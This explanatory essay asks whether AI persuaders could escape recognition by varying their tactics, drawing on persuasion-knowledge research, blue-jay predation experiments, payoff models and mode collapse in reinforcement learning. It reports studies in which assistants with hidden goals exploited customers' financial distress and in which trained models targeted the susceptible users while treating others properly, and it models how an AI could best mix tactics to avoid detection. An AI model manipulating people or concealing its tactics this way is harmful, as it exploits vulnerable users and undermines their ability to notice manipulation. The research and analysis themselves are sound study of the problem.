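# Can AI persuasion avoid recognition by varying its tactics from person to person?

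## How a persuasion tactic comes to be recognized

A persuasion tactic is a recognizable way of trying to change what someone believes or does, such as flattery, a stream of facts, or social proof, which means telling people that others have already agreed. People tend to get better at spotting a tactic the more often they encounter it, and a tactic often loses some of its force once people spot it. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now write persuasive messages too. A capable AI persuader might use different tactics on different people, or choose them at random, so that none becomes common enough for anyone to learn to recognize. However, trained language models have a strong tendency to repeat themselves.

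### How people learn a tactic

The website Upworthy once filled social media with headlines that held back a fact to make readers curious and promised a strong feeling to anyone who clicked. One announced a video that "might hurt to watch. Luckily, it might also explain why". Another said that most people in a clip do the right thing, but that the writer wanted to yell at the ones who come last. In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, Cory Doctorow (2018) recalled that readers found the style compelling, then simplistic, then annoying, and that by the time he wrote, it was at best ironic.

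Doctorow says that repetition, disappointment and experience also wore out the slogan "Use Pear's Soap", which advertisers once painted on brick walls in letters ten feet high and which presumably sold soap, and Farmville, an online farming game that drew in whole families before most players tired of it. Most people who try a slot machine soon find it dull, but a few never do. Casinos can live off those few, but a political campaign needs far more susceptible voters. In *with repetition most of us will become inured* (2018), a post on his blog Craphound, he claimed more generally that a large part of any population eventually adapts to any stimulus. That is a bold claim to base on recollection, without any measurements. A headline style can also fade because a platform stops showing it or because fashion changes, and from outside this would look much like learning.

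Consumer researchers describe this learning more exactly. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people believe about how others try to persuade them, and for the ways people respond. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as a kind of literacy in common marketing tactics. The target of a persuasion attempt also draws on knowledge of the topic and of the persuader.

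The model centers on a "change of meaning". People take a persuader's behavior at face value until they recognize it as a tactic, and then the same behavior means something else to them. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a diner who looks up a restaurant online and finds no hygiene inspection grade. A diner who has never thought about why a business might omit a grade will probably assume an oversight or a glitch, while one who has may suspect that the restaurant is hiding a bad grade.

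Recognition is the step at which a target or an observer identifies a message as an instance of a known persuasion tactic. It does not always lead to resistance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of the research, says only that the change in a message's meaning after recognition "may" do so. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* separates conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is noticing the tactic and the intent behind it, from evaluative persuasion knowledge, which is the critical attitude that can follow. The two often occur together. An and colleagues studied children aged eight and nine who had played an "advergame", a game that doubles as an advertisement, and found that only the children who saw it as advertising were more skeptical of it, according to *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge*.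 But a person can also recognize a tactic and approve of it. A shopper who notices that a seller is citing an independent safety test knows why the seller mentions it, and may reasonably trust the product more.

This gap makes recognition hard to study, because a drop in persuasion does not prove that anyone recognized a tactic. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that adapted to users' bodily signals, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the adaptation. The researchers did not attribute the lower ratings to persuasion knowledge, because they had not measured it and the disclosure always came at the midpoint of the session.

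People acquire persuasion knowledge through personal exposure or through warnings. Exposure takes time, because someone has to meet the same tactic repeatedly, and perhaps be harmed by it, before they come to expect it. The review of resistance research reports that this knowledge grows with age and with exposure to marketing, though even young children have some of it. A warning from a parent, a journalist or a label on the screen describes the tactic, so people can recognize it the first time they meet it. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbot avatars, cites earlier work in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a warning that came just in time.

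A persuader could in principle keep people from learning to recognize a tactic through repeated exposure by making sure that no individual meets it too often. But a single person who notices the tactic can still warn the others if there is a way to tell them. Warnings become even more powerful with pooling, which means comparing many people's encounters to find patterns that none of them could see alone.

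### Blue jays and digital moths

If a persuasion tactic works less well as it becomes more common, it shows what biologists call negative frequency dependence. Among prey animals, one cause of this pattern is apostatic selection, in which predators take the common forms of a species disproportionately often and overlook the rare forms, which then survive and multiply. Luuk Tinbergen, who studied small birds feeding in pine woods, proposed an explanation in 1960. He thought that after finding the same insect several times in a row, a bird carries a "searching image" of it, and the features in that image guide the rest of the hunt.

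Kamil and Bond (2001), in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*, describe how they and their colleagues tested this with captive blue jays. In the early version, the birds looked at photographs of tree trunks, half of which had a camouflaged moth resting on the bark. A jay that pecked at a moth got a piece of mealworm, and a jay that pecked at a picture without one had to wait thirty seconds. Some blocks of trials contained eight moths of one species, and others contained four each of two species in random order. The jays improved over the course of the single-species blocks but not the mixed ones. In a later test with computer-drawn moths, a run of one form made the birds worse at finding a different form if that form was harder to see than the first.

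Kamil and Bond then had six jays hunt a population of 240 digital moths, 80 of each of three forms. Moths that the jays found counted as dead, and those they missed bred overnight to bring the population back to 240, so each day was one generation. Whatever the starting mixture, the three forms moved toward the same numbers, with the best-camouflaged form somewhat more numerous. When the researchers reduced the most common form and added to a rarer one, the population returned to its earlier balance. The analysis traced this to negative feedback, in which the jays became more likely to detect a form as it became more common.

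The researchers also introduced new forms. The first spread until the jays caught on to it, then fell to about the same level as two of the original forms. Upworthy headlines followed roughly the same pattern. The second was extremely hard to see, and only two of the six jays learned to find it, even after fifty generations. It soon dominated the population and would have wiped out the other forms if the researchers had not kept at least five of each alive. So even a common form can escape detection if it is hard enough to see. Similarly, a persuader with a single tactic that passes for ordinary helpful conversation might have little need to vary it.

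The 1998 study used moth forms that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002) tested whether predators also drive prey to become more varied. Each of 200 digital moths had a chromosome that determined its wing pattern, and offspring inherited a recombined and slightly mutated version. Four jays hunted the moths over 100 generations. A moth that they overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth that they found. The researchers ran the experiment three times from the same starting population and compared the results with two sets of simulated control lines. In one set, the computer chose parents at random. In the other, it favored well-camouflaged moths about as strongly as the jays did, but ignored how common their pattern was.

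The index of diversity rose from 0.27 in the starting population to an average of 0.53 in the last five generations. Some of that increase was unrelated to rarity, since diversity also rose in both sets of controls. But all three lines that the jays hunted ended up more varied than the controls with equally strong selection for camouflage, which is the comparison that tests the hypothesis. Two of the three were also more varied than the lines that bred at random.

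When Bond and Kamil looked at individual moths, they found that a very well camouflaged moth was more likely to escape if it differed from the last one the jay had found. Looking different gave no measurable protection to moths that were easier to see. If persuasion works in a similar way, variety helps only with tactics that are already hard to tell from normal conversation, and people will recognize a crude sales pitch even if few of them have heard it before.

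### Where the comparison with moths breaks down

Two of the six jays in the experiment learned to find the best-hidden moth, but they had no way to tell the other four, which never learned. People tell each other about persuasion tactics in conversation and in print, so a tactic that any one person rarely encounters can still become widely known.

Unlike a jay, which can only learn what a moth looks like, people also reason about motives. Someone who knows that a caller earns a commission has reason to be suspicious before the caller tries any familiar tactic. Suspicion can also spread from one tactic to everything the source does. The review of resistance research describes people who generalize from one bad experience to a belief such as "all advertising is untruthful". Changing tactics doesn't help persuade someone with that belief, at least as long as they still see the message as advertising.

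A third difference is that people may not forget a tactic when it becomes rare. Jays respond to how common a form is at the moment, so they turn away from it once it becomes scarce, and its numbers recover. People build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, so their recognition of a tactic may depend on how often they have met it in total. If so, an audience will still know a tactic that a persuader has rested for a year, and rotating among tactics slows the learning without stopping it. Doctorow's account leaves this open. He was sure that Farmville's success was not coming back, but a commenter on his essay thought that five-second YouTube advertisements with just a product, a logo and a tagline resembled Pear's Soap advertising.

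Finally, a message may still persuade someone who recognizes it as persuasion, whereas a moth is gone once a jay finds it. Experiments on people are needed to find out how often they notice AI persuasion and how much noticing it protects them.

### Measuring variety

To judge whether a persuader varies its tactics, one has to separate the tactic from its content and wording, which change more easily. Suppose a charity writes that 4,000 households in your town have already given. The tactic is social proof, the content is the claim about the households, and the wording is the particular sentence. A writer could rephrase the sentence a hundred times, or replace the households with nurses or football fans, and every version would still use social proof. The Upworthy headlines varied in both wording and content, and readers still learned to see through them.

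A persuader can vary its tactics in two main ways. Personalization means choosing content or tactics based on what the persuader knows or infers about the individual, such as offering statistics to an engineer and flattery to someone who seems insecure. Personalizing only the content does not change the tactic. Randomization means choosing among tactics by chance, regardless of the target.

Both depend on the persuader being able to vary its tactics, which a language model's training can affect. A model first learns to predict text, and post-training then shapes its behavior through examples, human preferences or rewards. Mode collapse is the concentration of a trained model's outputs on a few answers where many would be acceptable. Such a model might be able to describe thirty tactics when asked for a list and still use the same two or three in nearly every conversation.

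Counting the tactics that appear at least once would therefore be misleading. A better measure is the effective number of tactics, which is the number of equally common tactics that would be as diverse as the mixture actually in use. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the tactics, then

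effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If a persuader uses flattery in 80% of messages, social proof in 10% and a stream of facts in the other 10%, the entropy is 0.179 for flattery plus 0.230 for each of the other two, or 0.639 in all. The effective number of tactics is the exponential of the entropy, about 1.9, so the mixture is slightly less diverse than an even split between two tactics. With equal shares the effective number would be exactly 3, and with shares of 98%, 1% and 1% it would be about 1.1.

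The effective number also depends on whose messages are counted. Suppose each of ten tactics suits a different tenth of the population. A persuader who personalizes perfectly, and never changes its judgment of a person, has an effective number of 10 across the population but 1 for each individual. Each person meets the same tactic every time, like a jay in a single-species block. A persuader who chooses among the ten at random, with equal probability, has an effective number of 10 across the population and, over enough messages, close to 10 for each individual. Everyone then meets the same ten tactics, so one person's warning about any of them is useful to all the others.

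## The case that a persuader can vary its tactics to stay unrecognized

No one seems to have published the full argument that an AI persuader could stay unrecognized by varying its tactics, but several writers have defended parts of it. Daniel Kokotajlo came close to the whole in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he wrote when GPT-3 was a recent advance. He noted that people have defended themselves against propaganda partly by growing wise to it. AI tools might outrun this defense, he thought, because they can learn constantly from the whole population, while earlier propagandists relied on slower and noisier signals. Kokotajlo's persuader wins by learning faster than its targets. A persuader that varies its tactics would win because its targets hardly learn at all. That argument can be reconstructed in four premises:

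1. People learn to recognize a tactic only after repeated encounters with it, either their own or those of people who warn them.
2. A capable persuader has many tactics that work.
3. It can choose a tactic for each person, or for each message, at little cost.
4. Its conversations are private, so the people it talks to rarely compare them.

If all four conditions hold, the persuader can keep every tactic too rare for people to learn to recognize, and that rarity protects each tactic as it protects a rare moth from a jay. Whether the persuader would bother depends on how much it loses by being recognized.

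### How many tactics there are

Persuasion researchers disagree on how many tactics there are. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, cite lists of 6, 40, 64 and more than 100, and attribute the range partly to how finely each author divides the tactics. They used the shortest list, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity (people return favors), scarcity, authority, commitment (people try to act in line with what they have said or done), consensus (also called social proof), and liking. A persuader can use different tactics to make the same request. To get users to exercise more, a digital coach can have them set targets, pair them with other users, or pass on a fitness instructor's advice.

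A long list of tactics may still give a persuader few ways to avoid recognition. Someone who has learned to distrust "only two rooms left" will probably also distrust "offer ends tonight", even if a researcher classifies them as different tactics. The persuader needs tactics that people have to learn to recognize one by one, and a taxonomy does not show how many of those exist.

The tactics that work best may also be the ones that people already know. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes guessed that persuading most people relies largely on "fairly standard tactics", rhetorical flourish, and faking empathy and membership of the right group. Kokotajlo expected more room for novelty, because he thought that many strategies are tricky to use and work only after someone has found the version that suits a specific target. Human persuaders lack the time and data for that search, but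 a system with access to millions of conversations with similar people might manage it. In an example with invented figures, he imagined a tool reporting that 90% of people in some demographic get flustered by a particular challenge, and that half of those change their minds if the conversation then turns sympathetic and moves on. But a persuader with such a tool would have reason to use the routine on everyone in the demographic, which would make it common and therefore easier to recognize.

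### The cost of choosing for each person

Advertisers have mostly repeated the same message because a new one for each customer would cost too much. A company cannot film a celebrity in hundreds of personalized ads, as Burtell and Woodside pointed out in *Artificial Influence* (2023), but a chatbot that plays someone's romantic partner can fit a sponsor's message to that person. It can also draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. The marketing professor Jacob Teeny calls the result the "industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion?* Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that traditional advertising and propaganda have to appeal broadly, while a model that knows a user's values and biases can pick the arguments that will work on that user.

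Barnes saw the shortage of personal attention as the main limit on persuasion today. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do, but no campaign can give every voter that kind of attention. Practice is also affordable by her estimate, since $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI. But she noted that what people say they believe right after a conversation doesn't reliably predict what they will believe or do later. Practice of this kind would mostly teach a system to produce short-term changes in what people say they believe.

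To personalize, a persuader also has to know something about the person. Before chatbots were common, the law professor Ryan Calo feared that firms would analyze records of people's behavior to find each consumer's weaknesses, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). A firm might, for example, show someone an ad when they are tired. A chatbot may not need such records, because people tell it about their troubles.

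Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how customer-service assistants use what customers tell them. They gave 15 language models 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option each model recommended. Then they gave the model hidden instructions to steer the customer toward the other option. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without these instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

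Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. To check that the models were responding to the weakness itself, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across the nine open-source models, a plainly stated goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said the opposite. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. There was no such effect for customers who had nobody to talk to, and the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than those who said the opposite.

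So a business can get most of these models to exploit what a customer reveals just by adding one sentence to their instructions. This is good evidence that fitting a message to a person takes little effort, but weaker evidence that the tactics vary. Turning a stated worry into a reason to buy is arguably a single tactic, whether the worry is about debt or nerves, and a customer who had learned to spot it in one form could probably spot it in the other.

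### Who gets to compare

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. Her short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has the information to pick the argument that would sway her, and nobody else sees its answer. Lachman points out that societies often rely on the press and public outcry to expose dishonest campaigns, but argues that a campaign with a different message for every person leaves no trace for them to find.

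Varied tactics can still leave a trace. The nurse can show the conversation to a colleague, and whoever runs the chatbot may have a record of what it told each of them. But comparing conversations takes effort, and people have little reason to do it unless they already suspect something.

A tactic can also stay rare because few people are susceptible to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would reward a harmful reply. In conversations that resembled therapy, the models learned to identify those users from cues in the context and treated everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. A user who asked others about the model would hear almost entirely from people it had treated properly, although no one had instructed it to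 hide anything. The same training doesn't reward the model for varying its tactics among the susceptible 2%, so those users could still learn to recognize them from their own experience.

### When variation pays

A persuader that switches to a weaker tactic gives up some success. It comes out ahead only if people's recognition of the stronger tactic would have cost it more. A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Let eᵢ be the success rate of tactic i when people do not recognize it, and let pᵢ be its share of the persuader's messages. Recognition removes a fraction c·pᵢ of the tactic's effect, where c is the cost of recognition. This builds in negative frequency dependence. The persuader chooses the shares that maximize

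payoff = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ · (1 − c · pᵢ)

Suppose it has three tactics, with success rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Cost of recognition (c) | Payoff from the best tactic alone | Best mix of the three tactics | Payoff from the best mix | Effective number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.240 | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.241 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.190 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 41%, 36%, 23% | 0.136 | 2.9 |

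When c is 1, a persuader that always uses its best tactic achieves nothing, because everyone recognizes the tactic and recognition removes its whole effect. Mixing tactics raises the payoff to 0.136, and the proportions don't have to be exact, since an even split yields 0.133. When c is 0.2, the best mix produces only one more success per thousand messages than the best tactic alone, which would hardly be worth the effort.

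The threshold follows from the payoff formula. Increasing tactic i's share of messages raises the payoff at a rate of eᵢ(1 − 2c·pᵢ). The 2 appears because an extra message can itself be recognized and also makes every other message with that tactic easier to recognize. If the persuader uses only its best tactic, the rate is 0.30(1 − 2c), while the first few messages with the next-best tactic would add at a rate of 0.20. Adding the next-best tactic therefore raises the payoff only if c is above one sixth. Adding the weakest of the three doesn't raise it until c reaches about 0.58.

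How much of its effect a tactic loses when people recognize it probably differs from tactic to tactic. Flattery seems to lose a lot. According to *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, ingratiation depends on the target not recognizing it as manipulation, and it backfires when it becomes obvious. A tactic that backfires whenever people recognize it would have a c above 1. But in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants clearly noticed when an AI was tailoring its case to their context, and their rankings still moved toward the AI's. That suggests a small loss, though noticing that a message is personal is not the same as recognizing the tactic in it. The loss might be close to zero for a stream of accurate facts, which readers can recognize as persuasion and still find convincing. A persuader whose strongest tactic works just as well when recognized has no reason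 to vary it.

The model also assumes that people recognize a tactic in proportion to how common it is, but they may be much slower than that. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that even with explicit warnings and prominent labels, only about 35% of the products participants identified as sponsored actually were. Slow recognition makes variety less useful. Variety might even hurt the persuader if suspicion spreads, because each additional tactic gives people another chance to catch it and stop believing the rest of what it says.

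### Fitting the person or drawing at random

Whether a persuader does better by personalizing its tactics or choosing them at random depends on whose encounters people learn from. Suppose people fall into three equal groups, each most vulnerable to a different one of three tactics. That tactic succeeds with the group's members at a rate of 0.30, and the other two succeed at 0.10. Before recognition, a persuader that personalizes succeeds at a rate of 0.30, while one that chooses evenly at random averages about 0.17.

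If people learn from the experience of the whole population, each tactic has a share of one third under either method. Personalizing then yields more however much recognition hurts the persuader, and with c at 1 it yields 0.20, against 0.11 for random choice. But if people learn only from their own encounters, the personalizing persuader has shown each person the same tactic every time. With c at 1, personalizing then yields zero, while random choice still yields 0.11. The two methods yield the same at a c of about 0.55, and below that personalizing yields more.

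This example favors personalization because it assumes that people differ a great deal and that the persuader can tell them apart. Some evidence supports large differences. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier work in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could backfire for up to 35% of people. Studies of AI persuasion are less clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and describes their findings on personalization as conflicting. One study found that messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. If people differ little, a persuader gains little from personalizing and still has to repeat the same tactics on each person.

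Kaptein and van Halteren built a system that combined the two methods. It sent reminder emails to users of an activity monitor who had not uploaded their data for some days, and they tested it on 1,129 people over six months. For each user, the system kept a "persuasion profile", which is a set of estimates of how well each tactic works on that person. The estimate for a tactic starts at the average for other people and shifts with the user's own responses:

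estimated success rate = (k + M·μ) / (n + M)

In this formula, n is the number of times the user has received the tactic, k is the number of times it worked, μ is its average success rate among other people, and M sets how much weight that average gets. Suppose an appeal to authority works 70% of the time on other people but has worked on this user 3 times out of 10. If M is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7)/20, or 50%.

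Kaptein and van Halteren describe a system that chooses tactics partly by chance. For each tactic, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the evidence so far, then sends the tactic with the highest draw. At first the ranges are wide, so the system tries every tactic. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the system tends to settle on one tactic for each user. They report that adapting to users in this way made the system more effective. They used randomness to find the best tactic, so the variety fades once the system has found it.

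Such a system could respond to recognition without measuring it. If a user sees through a tactic and stops reacting, the tactic's estimated success rate falls until the system switches to another. The switch would be slow because old successes still count. A tactic that has worked 70 times out of 100 and then fails ten times in a row still has a success rate of 64%.

### People who start out suspicious

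A tactic that nobody recognizes can still fail. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most attempts at mass persuasion fail, because people are hard to fool. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he objects to describing persuasion as an arms race, since that implies people started out gullible and slowly became skeptical. He thinks humans started out wary and evolved to be more open. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. Humans came to accept far more information from each other than other apes do, and they could do so safely because they also check what they hear and who is telling them. Mercier calls this combination "open vigilance".

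On this account, people doubt claims they find too implausible and judge other claims mainly by their source. A persuader without a trusted name would then do badly even with a tactic its audience had never seen. In the payoff model, this means the success rates are low even when the audience doesn't recognize the tactic. If all three rates were halved, the best mix of tactics would stay the same and the payoff would halve.

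Barnes accepts much of this. She argues on evolutionary grounds that people who were easy to manipulate would have lost out, so a short conversation with an untrusted stranger should rarely change anyone's important choices. She worries more about an AI that people have come to trust. An assistant that is reliably right about things its users can check, such as local news or how good a product is, may become the one they ask about things they can't check. It would pass Mercier's test of the source by earning a good record, and might then have little need to vary its tactics.

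Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a different reply, that an AI may never trigger people's vigilance. He describes vigilance as a search for reasons to doubt a message, which people provisionally accept if they find none. A salesperson's commission is one such reason, but an AI assistant has no visible stake in what its users believe, and it is fluent, warm and attentive. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals", meaning that they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person. For example, a person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong.

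If Maynard is right, even a worn-out tactic might work again when an assistant uses it. Burtell and Woodside give the example of "this is the best product ever". The US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate such claims, presumably because customers easily recognize them as an advertiser's puffery. Customers may take the same words much more seriously from an AI assistant they trust.

Maynard presents his idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and he limits it to AI intended to be helpful. Applying it to a deliberate persuader is a further step, though perhaps not a large one, since the assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested had a goal the customer could not see. Maynard also expects people to stay vigilant in some cases, such as when they have been warned that the system may mislead them, have often seen it make mistakes, know the subject well, or are comparing its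 answers with other sources.

He adds that much of human vigilance is learned. People became skeptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they could become skeptical of AI advice in the same way, whatever tactics the AI used.

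## The case that trained models will repeat themselves

A company with a thousand salespeople gets some variety in its tactics without trying, because the salespeople have different habits. A customer who sees through one salesperson may still fall for the next. A company that sells through a language model uses the same model in every conversation. If the model tends to flatter, it flatters millions of people, and they all get practice at spotting flattery.

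Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* that because most people hear from many humans but consult the same model, a model that is less varied than a group of humans can narrow the thinking of everyone who relies on it. This lack of variety could also make an AI persuader easier to recognize. Suppose a model uses one tactic in 80% of its conversations. Someone who has ten conversations with it will meet that tactic about eight times. If the model instead used twenty tactics equally often, the same person would usually meet any given tactic at most once.

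On this view, having many tactics and talking to people privately does little to help an AI persuader avoid recognition. Someone who has seen the same tactic eight times can recognize it without comparing conversations with anyone else. If models from different companies tend to use the same tactics, people who learn to spot a tactic in one chatbot will also spot it in others.

### What reward training aims for

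One reason to expect repetition comes from reinforcement learning, which is often part of post-training. The model produces replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give replies like those that scored well. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to preserve what it already does well. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Training then tries to maximize

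average reward − β · (KL divergence from the starting model)

The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

- x is the prompt, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it replies, including whatever it knows about the person.
- y is a possible reply.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x.
- π\*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal trained model gives it.
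- R(x,y) is the reward for that reply to that prompt.
- β sets how strong the penalty is.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each reply is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values for all possible replies.

That total cancels out for any two replies, so the odds between them are the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). A modest difference in how well two tactics work can therefore become a very large difference in how often the model uses them. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to use either tactic, and β is 0.02. If one tactic earns 0.1 more reward than the other, the trained model uses it about 148 times as often, and the model's effective number of tactics is 1.04. If the gap is only 0.01, the split is about 62% to 38%, and the effective number is 1.94.

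GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that with common settings, even a training run that worked perfectly would produce a model with little variety, because such a model best satisfies the training objective. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β, at which the model in effect has a single answer. A reward gap of 0.01 then gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer. They add that rewarding the model for entropy, instead of penalizing its distance from the starting model, leads to the same exponential differences.

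The persuader described earlier has three tactics, which succeed at rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose a model starts out using the three equally, and a developer trains it with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. With β at 0.02, the trained model uses the best tactic in 99.3% of its messages. With β at 0.1, it uses the three tactics in 67%, 24% and 9% of its messages. If recognition could remove a tactic's whole effect, the persuader's best mix would be 41%, 36% and 23%. Training isn't designed to produce that mix, because the reward for a reply doesn't depend on how often the model uses the same tactic elsewhere. Once people recognize the tactic, it will earn less reward, but retraining may just shift the model to the next one.

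When two tactics earn exactly the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the trained model uses them in the same ratio as the starting model. If the starting model flatters people nine times as often as it cites social proof, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that it prevents mode collapse. An exponential is never zero, so the ideal model keeps some probability on every reply the starting model could give. The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability alone does little to help a persuader stay unrecognized. At odds of 148 to 1 in favor of one tactic over another, the rarer one appears in about 6,700 of every million conversations. Someone who has twenty conversations has a 13% chance of ever meeting it.

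### Whether equal rewards are enough

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that models collapse even when several answers earn the same reward. They examine how the model changes during training as well as where it should end up. A model learns from the replies it produces, and it produces its likely replies more often. In their equations, the push on each reply equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's average.

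Suppose two tactics always succeed. The model uses the first 40% of the time and the second 30%, and the remaining 30% of the time it tries something that fails. The average reward is 0.7, so both tactics have an advantage of 0.3. The push is 0.12 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the first tactic's lead grows even though both work equally well.

Sinha and colleagues say that this happens with or without a penalty, but they derive it from an objective that has none. With a KL penalty, two equally rewarded replies should return to their starting odds if training runs to the end. The experimental results are also mixed. Sinha and colleagues trained a model to move around a grid with several equally good regions, and under ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus it settled on just one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu,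 Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) used a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning kept both regions whenever there was any KL penalty.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable approximation, even though developers don't always use an explicit penalty and rarely train a model until it stops changing. Their reason is that a model that starts from π₀ and stops training early usually stays close to π₀.

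The paper studies self-distillation, a newer method that narrows a model further. A copy of the model is given a correct answer and then guides the model's other attempts. The copy favors attempts that resemble that answer, which is usually a typical one. In the toy problem, self-distillation ended up in a single region at every penalty strength. On science questions, models trained this way did better on the first attempt than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but their further attempts seldom solved anything new. A company that chose its training method by first-attempt success would pick self-distillation and might never notice the loss of variety.

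### Raters who prefer the familiar

The reward itself can favor repetition. Developers often base it on the judgments of human raters, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text. The psychology they cite suggests that people like what they have met before and find easily read text more truthful. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

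r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π₀(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how useful the reply really is. The middle term measures how typical it is, since a model that has learned to predict human text gives typical text a higher probability. The weight α is how much raters care about typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

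If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1 and training exaggerates the starting model's preferences. Suppose two tactics are equally useful and the starting model splits 60% to 40% between them. Without typicality bias, the split would stay the same. With γ at 5, it becomes 88% to 12%.

To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters gave the more typical reply a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models measured typicality. But the more typical of two equally correct replies may also be clearer or better organized, so the estimate probably partly reflects real differences in quality.

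Typicality bias could also hurt a persuader by pushing the model toward tactics that people already know. Human writing is full of flattery and social proof, so these are probably among the tactics that a model trained on it is most likely to use. A developer could avoid the raters' bias by rewarding sales or changed opinions directly. The people being persuaded may, like the raters, respond well to familiar text, but familiar wording can make a message more convincing even if a familiar tactic makes it less so.

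### How much models repeat themselves

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition in more than 70 models. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

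Responses from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a short sales description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers from 25 models formed two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

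In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models and 12 topics, and used a language model to label the metaphors for time in 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. They also labeled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, where the river's share was 90.2% and the share for the weaver and related metaphors was 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main groups.

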